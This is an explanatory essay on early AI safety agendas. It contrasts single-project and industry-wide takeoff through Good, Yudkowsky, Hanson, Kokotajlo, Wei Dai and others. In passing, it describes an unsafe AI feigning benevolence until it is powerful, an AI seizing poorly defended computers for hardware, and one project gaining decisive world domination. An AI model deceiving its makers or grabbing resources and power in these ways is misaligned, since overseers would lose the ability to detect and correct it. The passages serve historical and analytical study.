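# One self-improving AI project or industry-wide progress: two pictures in the early AI safety agendas

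## The two pictures and the terms they use

AI safety is the field of research on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. One strand began around 2000 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit whose staff expected machines to surpass humans at intellectual work. Planning for such machines requires some idea of how they will arrive, and two pictures of this recur in the early writing.

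In one picture, a single project builds an AI system that can improve its own design. The improvements come too quickly for rivals to copy them in time, so the project ends up far ahead of everyone else. In the other, many developers improve their systems in parallel. They publish and sell their methods and copy each other's, so no developer gets far ahead, although the field as a whole may move very fast. If one project will decide the outcome, safety depends mostly on its people and the system they build. If many will, safety also depends on developers who care little about it and on whether the careful ones can keep up.

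### Self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

The idea behind the single-project picture is older than the field of AI safety. I. J. Good, a British statistician, set it out in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth).

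Good had described the same loop in plainer terms in 1962. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They would then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and with a little more money a "baby Newton". They would teach the baby Newton how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

A seed AI is an AI built to understand and redesign itself, starting below the level it is meant to reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, claimed the term as his own in a mailing-list message of 26 November 1999, where he described a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. His correspondent remembered a philosophy list discussing "seed AI" some eight months earlier and had taken it for a fashionable name for artificial life, so the term did not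 yet have a settled meaning. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) gave a fuller account. Programmers first build a complete but feeble general intelligence. The system then works on small parts of itself, where the programmers have supplied clear measures of performance, and takes on larger parts as it comes to understand its own design. Yudkowsky insisted that programmers would still have to do the hard work of building general intelligence first, because self-improvement helps only once there is some intelligence to apply.

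Recursive self-improvement is the wider process in which an AI's gains in ability help it, or its successors, make further gains. Unlike a program that just tunes its own settings, a recursively improving AI also gets better at making improvements. The definition doesn't limit the process to one machine or one company. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) included an AI that writes its successor, a population of AIs that does so, and an AI that earns money to rent more computers.

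Whether such a process explodes depends on its returns. Yudkowsky borrowed a quantity from nuclear physics to make the point: *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a reactor. Applied loosely to AI, *k* is the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. A first gain of one unit then leads to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

If *k* is 0.5, the total approaches 2 and the process dies out, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". If *k* is slightly above 1, growth continues at a steady exponential rate, much as the world economy has grown. If *k* is far above 1 and each round is short, the result is Good's explosion.

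The length of a round matters as much as *k* does. In the first man-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* reached 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose so slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offered the reactor as a simple process to think with and said he was not arguing by analogy. He presented the real value of *k* for AI as an open problem.

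He also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up. An economy full of digital workers, each as capable as a human, might double in size every few months without containing anything smarter than a person.

### Lead, spillover and the two kinds of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI capability rises steeply. A project's lead is how much sooner it reaches a given capability than its nearest rival. Spillover is the part of a project's improvement that rivals gain by copying, buying or reading about its work, or by hiring its staff.

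Yudkowsky used spillover to explain why the country with the most knowledge has not pulled further ahead every year, even though it should if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. He noted that China was growing at about 8% a year against Australia's 3% because it could easily import what others had already worked out. In the opposite case, early humans' genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool, and the gap between the two species widened.

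A project's lead can grow even when spillover is strong. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, described a simple model in which each project makes innovations and chooses whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use the public stock plus its own hoard. Suppose the public stock is 100 innovations, one project has hoarded 12, and nine others have hoarded 10 each. The leader can use 112 innovations and each of the others only 110, although the other nine are far more inventive in total, with 90 secrets between them. How long the lead lasts depends on leaks, spies and how easily rivals can copy what the leader sells. Kokotajlo pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb.

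A local takeoff is a rapid rise in capability confined to one project, which pulls far ahead of all others. In a distributed takeoff, capability rises rapidly across many developers and none pulls far ahead. Yudkowsky called distributed takeoff "global" and described an extreme version of each kind.

| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Sharing | Designs differ too much for code to carry over, and leaders keep their results secret | Systems are alike enough to trade code and methods, and selling an innovation pays better than hoarding it |
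| Where an AI's improvements come from | Its own changes to itself | The wider economy of AIs and published research |
| Effect of more hardware | One system grows and keeps one set of goals | Large systems split into parts with goals of their own |
| A small lead | Widens until seven days are enough to shut rivals down | Stays small, as laggards catch up on cheap knowledge |
| Outcome | A single decision-maker, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton | Much trade and no overall coordination |

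Yudkowsky warned that the features in these rows need not occur together. A field could have very few leading projects that copy each other freely, or hundreds that share nothing.

### Speed and spread

People who argue about takeoff often confuse how fast capability rises with whether it rises in one project or in many. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) collects the definitions in use, because people meant quite different things by "slow" and "fast". Bostrom measured speed by the time it takes to get from a system of roughly human level to one that vastly exceeds all of humanity combined. He called a takeoff slow if this took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano looked instead at how abruptly economic growth would accelerate, and neither measure refers to the number of developers.

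Each of the four combinations has been described by someone. Yudkowsky expected a sudden rise in one project. The economist Robin Hanson expected a very fast rise across a whole economy, with output doubling within months. His view is often called "slow takeoff", which Barnett considered misleading because Hanson's objection was to the idea of one project outrunning the rest. Christiano expected gradual progress among many developers. Kokotajlo reported hearing him say that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", so "gradual" here means without sudden jumps, and the progress could still take little time.

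Kokotajlo supplied the remaining case, gradual progress with one project in front. He accepted Christiano's slogan but still gave a probability of 30% or more that a single project would gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. He reasoned that a great power with a 30-year lead during the industrial era could have conquered everyone else, and that if progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and about 4 months would give the same advantage.

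Later in the post, Kokotajlo compares a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the earlier era, but his multiplier gives 5 to 50 years, and the lead passes the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. Within a few months, he also decided that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the flaw and offers a repaired version of the argument. The post is good evidence that the combination makes sense, but weak evidence that it is likely.

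The speed of AI progress is hard to separate from its spread across projects. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a public wiki, has one column for a discontinuity in AI development and another for a single project getting massively ahead. Yudkowsky's scenario has a yes in both columns, Christiano's has a no in both, and Kokotajlo's has a no for the discontinuity and a yes for the single project. But the heading of the first column explains a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined, so the column about speed also depends on spread.

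How fast AI improves and how widely that progress is spread across projects are separate questions, but an answer to one can constrain the other. Yudkowsky imagined an extreme case, which he did not believe himself, in which a trick gives its finder superintelligence five seconds after discovery. No rival is likely to find the same trick in those five seconds, so the finder wins no matter how many projects there are. The importance of a lead depends on its length relative to the takeoff, so a one-year lead that would decide a week-long takeoff would matter little in one that lasts fifty years.

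The speed of the rise and its spread across projects affect safety in different ways. A fast rise leaves people little time to notice and correct a fault, whether it involves one system or a thousand. Spread affects how many developers have to get things right. Yudkowsky wrote that in the local case, the main need is for the leading project to put enough effort into "Friendly AI", his name for AI that benefits people and does not harm them. In the distributed case, partial success would still help, since even if only some of the systems were friendly, they would direct some resources to human purposes. He did not consider the distributed case safer, because someone would still have to solve the technical problem before the rise began. Humans, who cannot install new cognitive algorithms in their own heads, would also tend to be left behind by an economy of machines trading with each other.

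### The documents in order of date

The Singularity Institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. It did so because it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and agreed to avoid confusion between the two organizations (MIRI, 2013). Later copies of its older papers carry the new name, so a paper from 2001 can look like a MIRI publication.

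- 1965: I. J. Good, of Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.
- 2001: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Singularity Institute, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.
- 2002: Yudkowsky, Singularity Institute, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*.
- 2008: Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, and Yudkowsky debate takeoff on a blog. MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for a sudden local takeoff.
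- 2013: Yudkowsky, MIRI, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.
- 2014: Nick Bostrom, University of Oxford, *Superintelligence*.
- 2014: Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, MIRI, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the institute's technical research agenda.
- 2016: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
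- 2016 to 2018: Paul Christiano, at OpenAI for most of the period, essays on alignment and takeoff.
- 2018: OpenAI, *Charter*.

### Reading an agenda for its assumptions

Few of these authors say how many projects they expect to reach advanced AI, so readers have to infer it. They can do so safely only if they separate three kinds of evidence: what the author states, what the research problems presuppose, and what commentators have since read into the work.

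In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky says he leans towards the local scenario and usually writes about a single thing taking off, mostly because he expects the returns on self-improvement to be very large. He adds that Hanson's arguments and the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had moved him somewhat towards taking the distributed scenario seriously. These statements don't establish what he thought twelve years earlier.

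In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky ruled out any safety measure that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force. These requirements presuppose that AI may pass the human level very quickly, a possibility he states outright. They don't indicate how widely such AI would spread, because they would make equal sense for one system or for hundreds, and in the same passage he writes of "AIs" in the plural.

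Commentary is the least reliable of the three. Kokotajlo's post opens by describing "the original Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm", in which one project builds one AI that improves itself and gains a decisive advantage. He says he is paraphrasing things he has heard people say. The description shows how some people remembered the earlier writing in 2019, and it cannot substitute for that writing.

Two questions apply to every document on the list: what its author counted as a safety problem, and whom the author expected to solve it. Good answered both in his 1965 paper, in a proviso that Yudkowsky left out when he quoted the paper in 2013. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His safety problem was control, and he expected the machine to help solve it. He wrote of "the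 first" such machine and did not mention whether another laboratory might soon have a second.

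## The Singularity Institute's plan to build the first self-improving AI

*Creating Friendly AI* describes a "default" scenario in which a single seed AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, then reaches the limits of technology as fast as physics allows. Yudkowsky thought this was both the most likely outcome and the one with the highest stakes. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and for more than a decade he expected the institute, or a team much like it, to build that first system.

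### Why the first system's goals would matter most

Yudkowsky expected a superintelligent AI to develop molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. With these machines, it would not need human factories, soldiers or customers. He concluded that the first self-modifying AI to pass the human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". It could already control the world before any later AI was built, so people could not count on fixing a bad first AI by building a better one.

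In *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, thought the values that programmers write into a superintelligence, deliberately or not, might matter in the same way as the contents of a probe sent towards distant solar systems. If people launched the probe just before the expansion of the universe put those systems permanently out of reach, its contents would be the only things from Earth that could ever affect them.

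Yudkowsky did not think such power had to be tyrannical. People guard against concentrated power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and he saw no need for an AI to share that tendency. He described a "Transition Guide", an AI that would develop nanotechnology safely and guide humanity through the change. It might then become a "Sysop", a superintelligence that works like an operating system for all the matter in human space and makes it impossible to harm people without their permission. Yudkowsky used the Sysop as an extreme case to show how much could depend on an AI's goals. No rival, court or electorate could overrule such a system, so people's protection would depend entirely on its goals.

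Yudkowsky also had an engineering reason to plan for the extreme case. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer designs the bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. By the same logic, a cautious designer of Friendly AI assumes a takeoff of weeks or hours and no chance to shut the AI down. By his rough calculation, a few million lives depend on an AI that controls traffic and billions depend on a superintelligence, so a 0.1% chance of the superintelligence should weigh as much as the certainty of the traffic controller.

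Although the plan was for a single system, Yudkowsky's list of assumptions classed "monolithic, singleton AI" as the less cautious one. He thought a cautious designer should prepare for many AIs with different goals, where one unfriendly AI among millions can severely damage humanity. He did not see rules for other developers as the remedy, and in the contents list he put a minus sign beside "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" and a plus sign beside "Selective Support".

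### Strategies that need everyone, a majority or one group

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky explained why he favoured a small team. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country or a profession, to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money for a particular task. Which strategy can work depends on what AI systems turn out to be capable of.

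| What the technology is like | What protects people |
|---|---|
| A bad AI can do damage but cannot cause a global catastrophe | Majoritarian: most developers copy known safe designs, perhaps under legislation |
| Institutions can tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and can take back any power they grant | Easy local: someone builds friendly AIs, and people choose them as allies |
| The first AI past some threshold decides the outcome | Hard local: someone makes that first AI friendly |
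| One bad AI can destroy humanity, and no friendly AI can stop people building more | Unanimous: nobody ever builds a bad one, which Yudkowsky considered impossible |

He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible because they are easier to carry out. Raising $100 million is hard, but changing policy worldwide is much harder. A campaign for majority support needs decades, luck and a public already willing to listen. He applied the same reasoning to attempts to hold technology back. One group can speed up a technology it wants, but slowing a dangerous one requires a majority to cooperate, and stopping it usually requires everyone to.

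The $100 million comparison covers the cost of an attempt and is little guide to its chance of success. Yudkowsky admitted that the hard local strategy poses a technical challenge of "extreme difficulty". The strategy was attractive because somebody would have to get Friendly AI right in only one place and at one time, but they would have to do it on the first try, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

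The strategy also requires what Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses a key threshold, such as the point at which self-improvement sustains itself. His example was again the lead that early humans gained over chimpanzees. For AI, he imagined a system that solves protein folding, orders the proteins it needs by courier and has working nanotechnology about a week later. He admitted that he had just thought this scenario up. In the same year, Hanson attacked his broader argument that one project could outpace the rest of the world.

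Yudkowsky (2008) could not calculate the odds of a sharp jump in intelligence, though he considered it the dominant probability. He argued instead that wrongly planning for slow growth would be worse than wrongly planning for a jump. If people plan for slow-growing AI and the first system turns out to decide everything, the plan fails catastrophically. If they prepare for a decisive first system and no jump comes, they can switch to making most AIs friendly, and their technical work is still useful. This is a good argument for doing the research but a weaker one for trying to finish first, because a race can do harm whether or not the jump comes, for instance by drawing in competitors.

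### Goals for all humanity, kept stable and right the first time

The builders of an AI that nobody can overrule need to give it goals that are acceptable to everyone, whereas a company that sells AI to many customers can let each of them decide what to use it for. In 2001, Yudkowsky first proposed "volition-based Friendliness", under which the AI should avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. He considered this the smaller part of the job. He called making the AI decide a given case correctly a problem of content, making it able to learn what is friendly a problem of acquisition, and making it *want* to learn a problem of structure. Only the problem of structure was unique to Friendly AI. Programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so the AI had to see their corrections as desirable.

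In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued against giving an AI a fixed list of values, because an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested instead an AI that does what people would have told it to do if they knew everything it knows, thought as fast as it does, and could reflect on and change themselves as it can.

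Yudkowsky had already named the fullest version of this idea "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004. "Volition" means what people want, "extrapolated" means that the AI works out what they would want with more knowledge and better thinking, and "coherent" means that it acts where those improved wishes agree. For example, a person who asks for a box because they think it holds a diamond does not want the box if the diamond is elsewhere. The AI would have to correct all of humanity's wishes in this way.

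The proposal left open how to combine wishes that still conflict after extrapolation. If a large majority still wanted a small minority dead, a simple vote would go against the minority. A rule protecting minorities would prevent this, but the programmers would then be making a moral choice for everyone, which the scheme was meant to spare them. They would also have to choose whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them.

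Good goals are of little use if the AI loses them while rewriting itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave a reason to hope that it would keep them. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that he knows would make him want to. An AI that correctly predicts the effects of its own modifications should likewise refuse changes that would corrupt its goals, though an AI with bad goals would have the same reason to refuse changes to them.

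The AI also has to predict those effects correctly many times. The 2010 paper mentions a million consecutive code changes, none of which may have a catastrophic effect. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the AI would get through all of them only about 37% of the time. A 99% chance of success would require a failure rate of about one in a hundred million per change. Ordinary testing cannot establish a rate that low, so the institute looked for mathematical guarantees about an AI's motives. MIRI's 2014 agenda extended that work.

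Testing is also unreliable because an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it is powerful, since its makers would destroy it if it showed its goals early. So the builders could not rely on an obvious failure to warn them, and after takeoff they could no longer make repairs. In 2001 Yudkowsky stated the requirement as "Get it right the first time", meaning that the first version to pass the human level must have no unrecoverable errors. A commenter in the forum discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* pointed out that MIRI was also racing researchers with an easier problem, since they could build a seed AI without making it friendly.

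### "'Someone' is us"

In a video that appeared online in 2011, Yudkowsky describes his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one. He sums up the institute's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." A commenter transcribed the video under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025).

The institute's formal statements were more modest. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the institute was too small to do all the necessary research and hoped to start programmes that others would join. They also wanted better methods of international cooperation, to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win. They doubted that a treaty restricting AI would hold, because AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make enforcement difficult.

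By 2013, MIRI's leaders disagreed about whether MIRI should try to build Friendly AI itself. In a footnote to *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism*, Muehlhauser explained that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or "a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less confident that MIRI should try. When they revised the bylaws that year, they agreed that MIRI's mission was to do research, educate, advise and, "as necessary", implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals. Muehlhauser hoped that implementing one would never be necessary. He knew that few people thought a non-profit had much chance of building one first, but he feared that the world's elites would ignore the problem until too little time remained for the mathematics.

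According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the organization shifted early that year from a mix of research and public outreach to a more exclusive focus on technical work. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues explained in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) that MIRI had to start making technical progress "since no one else will".

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has argued against the plan since 2004, when he suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying ways to enhance human intelligence. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he argues that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. MIRI gave it up largely because alignment, the task of making an AI reliably pursue the intended goals, proved so hard, but Wei Dai thinks the plan would have been bad even if alignment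 had been easy.

His main reason is that a small team cannot know that it has found every safety problem. Some are "illegible", meaning hard to notice or to explain to others. A cautious team would therefore never be confident enough to launch its AI, which makes the plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless. He compares this with cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs for anyone to check and still discovered years later that an assumption was false. A small team working fast and in secret would have a harder problem and fewer people checking its work.

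Some replies defend the team's ability to stop. One commenter recalls that Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2010 paper, predicted that a good team would hold itself to very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. MIRI later did confidential research, concluded that it would not work and changed course. This counts in MIRI's favour, but only as evidence that it could recognise a visible failure. Wei Dai worries about a design that seems to work, which MIRI never had. He thinks the world was lucky that MIRI's ideas fell so far short.

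Wei Dai also objects that MIRI intended to build its own controversial philosophy into the AI. Coherent extrapolated volition depends on a view of what makes moral claims true, and he thinks no team should settle such a question under a deadline, especially if most professional philosophers disagree with the team's answer. If the plan had succeeded, a small group would also have held the power to change the world at some point, without the consent of most of the people affected.

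Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that listing the plan's faults is not enough to reject it because, as he understood it, the argument for the plan was always that it was very bad but every alternative was worse. Another reply makes this comparison with a large international project, a kind of CERN for AI. Such a project would be more democratic, but it would still have to choose a philosophy and give a few people enormous power, and it might still miss hidden problems.

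Wei Dai's alternative was to delay AI while cloning or embryo selection produced more geniuses to work on the problem. The commenter answered that most existing geniuses do not work on AI safety, so more geniuses might just speed up everything, including dangerous AI. In 2008 Yudkowsky had also considered human enhancement but put his efforts into AI, mainly because he expected enhancement to arrive too late. He did not claim to be very confident that Friendly AI was the easier or safer route.

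Wei Dai's weakest charge is that the plan inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. His evidence is that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first encountered the idea of general AI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. As a commenter objected, the institute could have given talks and made introductions without planning to build an AI. The evidence suggests that Yudkowsky's publicity helped competitors get started, but it does not show that they were trying to beat the institute.

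People also disputed whether MIRI ever had such a plan. Wei Dai first described it as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world", then changed this to "world-altering" after objections. One objector, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered a different strategy of making technical progress, building up a research field and improving the judgement of the people who would make the key decisions. Others recalled a later plan for a more limited AI that would perform one large task to make the world safer, and one commenter tentatively dated the switch to around 2016. These memories mostly concern the years after 2013. The video and Muehlhauser's footnote are better evidence for the earlier period. They support Wei Dai's claim that there was an intention to build a Friendly AI, but they don't establish that this was a settled policy of the whole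 institute.

Byrnes's defence depends on whether anyone could have delayed AI for long enough to matter. Yudkowsky's 2008 classification suggested this was unlikely, since it placed a halt among the strategies that tend to need everyone's cooperation. MIRI now calls for a halt. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* ranked policy and communications above research and included an international agreement among MIRI's aims.

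## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate over one project or a whole economy

The Singularity Institute's plan made sense only if a single project could advance faster than everyone else. Robin Hanson disputed that one could in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he and Yudkowsky both wrote for. They exchanged posts for about a month, and in June 2011 they debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow far faster than it does now. They disagreed about whether the gains would stay with the system that made them or spread to everyone else.

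### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson opened the debate with *Fund UberTool?*, a business plan for an imaginary company that has found a set of tools unusually good for improving one another. Its engineers use each improved tool to improve the rest. UberTool sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

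Hanson saw little historical evidence that one project could outgrow the rest of the economy by improving its own tools. People have always used tools to improve other tools, and by his count no more than three bursts of mutual improvement had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The nearest real example of UberTool, his hypothetical company of this kind, was the team of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also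 need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Better software made the engineers only slightly faster at engineering, so each round of improvement added little to the next. One failed project is weak evidence about a process with a stronger loop, but anyone who expects such a process in AI has to explain why its loop would be stronger.

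### Yudkowsky's mechanism: gains that feed back inside one system

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements. Evolution improved human brains, and brains improved technology, but people have not used the technology to redesign their brains. He compared the difference to two ways of using the interest on bonds. An investor who spends the interest collects the same amount *m* every year, so the total collected after *t* years grows linearly, as *y* = *m*·*t*. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest has d*y*/d*t* = *m*·*y*, which gives the compound-interest curve *y* = e^(*mt*).

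A real AI would have several such loops feeding into each other. Yudkowsky expected them either to die out quickly or to run away, since smooth growth would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. Hanson was not persuaded, because in a real economy dozens of factors speed each other up and the economy still usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who models only two of these factors and leaves out diminishing returns can get a curve that goes to infinity.

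The course of events that Yudkowsky feared most went like this:

1. Programmers who only partly understand intelligence build an AI that is less clever than they are but works much faster.
2. The AI makes crude improvements to its own code, and each one helps it to find more.
3. It may then get far more hardware, by renting computers or by taking over poorly defended ones. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, but every later improvement would also run on the larger machine.
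4. It becomes able to do AI research as human researchers do it. It can now redesign all of itself, and the fastest part of the rise begins.

None of these steps explains why rivals would not do the same with the same improvements. Yudkowsky addressed this in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*. He argued that two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it and build further knowledge on that concept. Their thoughts would effectively be in different languages, even if the same programmers wrote both systems. In 2008 a programmer could get a database of chess games to train a new program, but could not buy the understanding of chess inside someone else's program. Code improvements written for one design were also of no use in another.

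Yudkowsky accepted that AIs might trade more general discoveries. But he argued that an AI able to understand another system's discovery and work it into its own design would already be able to do AI research. The takeoff would have started by then, so trade would come too late to keep the projects level.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea of an economy of specialist AIs, each doing one job at a human level and depending on the others for the rest. He compared this to an economy that can manufacture toasters but not dishwashers. A narrow program can beat people at chess, but he thought one that could replace a human biologist would need a whole mind, which could learn other jobs too.

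### Hanson's mechanism: many small pieces, traded and copied

The weak point in this argument was its evidence, which came from the AI field in 2008, when researchers were trying many incompatible designs and none had become dominant. In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts out that way. Inventors once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Then people learned what worked, popular approaches became hard to displace, and competitors made only small variations on an accepted design. Companies that sell software also try much harder than academic visionaries to follow common standards.

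Hanson distinguished an AI system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, meaning the many small pieces that developers can add or replace separately. He expected content to matter more. He thought developers with paying customers would adopt a common architecture and buy or copy each other's content. The more content they had, the faster they could accumulate more, so the whole sector might grow very quickly. A project that kept to itself would have to make all of its own content, and Hanson thought such projects rarely beat established groups that share.

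Hanson's model for this was Cyc, a long-running attempt to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. He admired it because its makers put knowledge first, while most AI researchers kept starting from scratch. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence lay in the ability to learn and that Cyc merely stored sentences.

Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what affects how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the rest. In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson wrote that the gap tends to be larger if past wins make future wins easier or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if information leaks, if firms share standards, or if they need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted all of these conditions and added two that he considered especially important: how different the competitors' designs are, and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its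 own further work. Hanson thought information had come to leak much more easily over time. One early form of life seems to have eliminated all the others, but far more competitors survived the arrival of farming and industry.

### How many insights, and how powerful?

By 7 December 2008, Hanson had concluded that the main disagreement was about locality, which depended on how many powerful insights about architecture remained and how fast a project could find them. He imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and so helps it find the next. Together they multiply its ability by 2²⁰, or about a million, which Hanson considered far too little to take over the world. Since the world has roughly ten billion people, he reckoned that a takeover would require about ten billion times the capacity of one person. An AI that starts at the human level would need 34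 such insights to reach that capacity, and Hanson expected it to start lower.

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that a better mind is equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. He pointed out that a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do a human's work. He thought that scientists spend so much thought on false leads and bad ideas that correcting these flaws alone would make the thinking part of research at least a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that a person can see a flaw in something without having any idea how to build it, as he could with a car whose bumper was too heavy.

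The 2011 debate raised much the same issues. Yudkowsky talked about a "brain in a box in a basement" and guessed that about ten insights were missing, perhaps only one or two of them important. Hanson pointed to everything people have accumulated since they acquired language. He argued that a group of humans with somewhat better brains, left alone in a forest, would still be outcompeted by the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky pointed to other animals, which have been adapting for millions of years longer than humans and cannot compete with them at all. The examples are compatible, since accumulated knowledge may decide a contest between similar minds while design decides one between very different minds. The question is then how different the leading AI would be from its nearest rival.

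They also disagreed about how to answer such a question. Hanson wanted to forecast with ideas, such as economists' models of growth, that had already proved useful on familiar cases, because anyone can invent a new theory that fits the past. Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have worked just before humans appeared. Hanson admitted that an observer limited to well-tested ideas might not have foreseen them. Yudkowsky objected that the economic models treated AIs as black boxes, cheaper than people but otherwise much the same, and so left out the change he thought would matter most.

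### The premise that decides the matter

Section 3.9 of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which contrasts extremely local and extremely global takeoffs, also considers when a developer would want to share an innovation. A novelist like Stephen King sells a book to hundreds of thousands of readers because he would earn much less by keeping it to himself. A developer will likewise sell an innovation if using it privately brings only a small gain. But in the extreme case of a trick that brings superintelligence within five seconds, Yudkowsky argued that the finder should refuse even a billion dollars for it, since keeping it secret would bring in more. Hanson's market in improvements therefore depends on returns being small or slow enough that developers earn more by selling their improvements than by hoarding them.

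The two outcomes might also be close enough that policy could decide which one happens. Yudkowsky suggested that people who preferred a single friendly AI to many competing ones could give a well-meaning project more money, computers or talent than its rivals. He thought this might work even if AI would otherwise have developed in many places at once. Such a project would still start at a disadvantage, because it would have to stop its AI from making some changes to itself until the AI could prove them safe.

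Benjamin Ross Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that self-improvement is a reason to expect a single winner only if it is the fastest way for an AI to progress. An AI that could improve faster by trading would progress along with the economy around it. If developers also share their algorithms or license them for a fee, anyone can assemble a leading AI whenever it is profitable, and a single winner becomes unlikely, but if they keep the algorithms secret, the leading project could get well ahead.

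Hoffman extends a simple model of takeoff from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An AI's intelligence *I* depends on its hardware *H*, which it can buy, and its software *S*, which it has to improve for itself. It puts a share *A* of its effort into software and uses the rest to earn money for hardware:

d*S*/d*t* = *b*·*I*·*A*

d*H*/d*t* = *c*·*I*·(1 − *A*)

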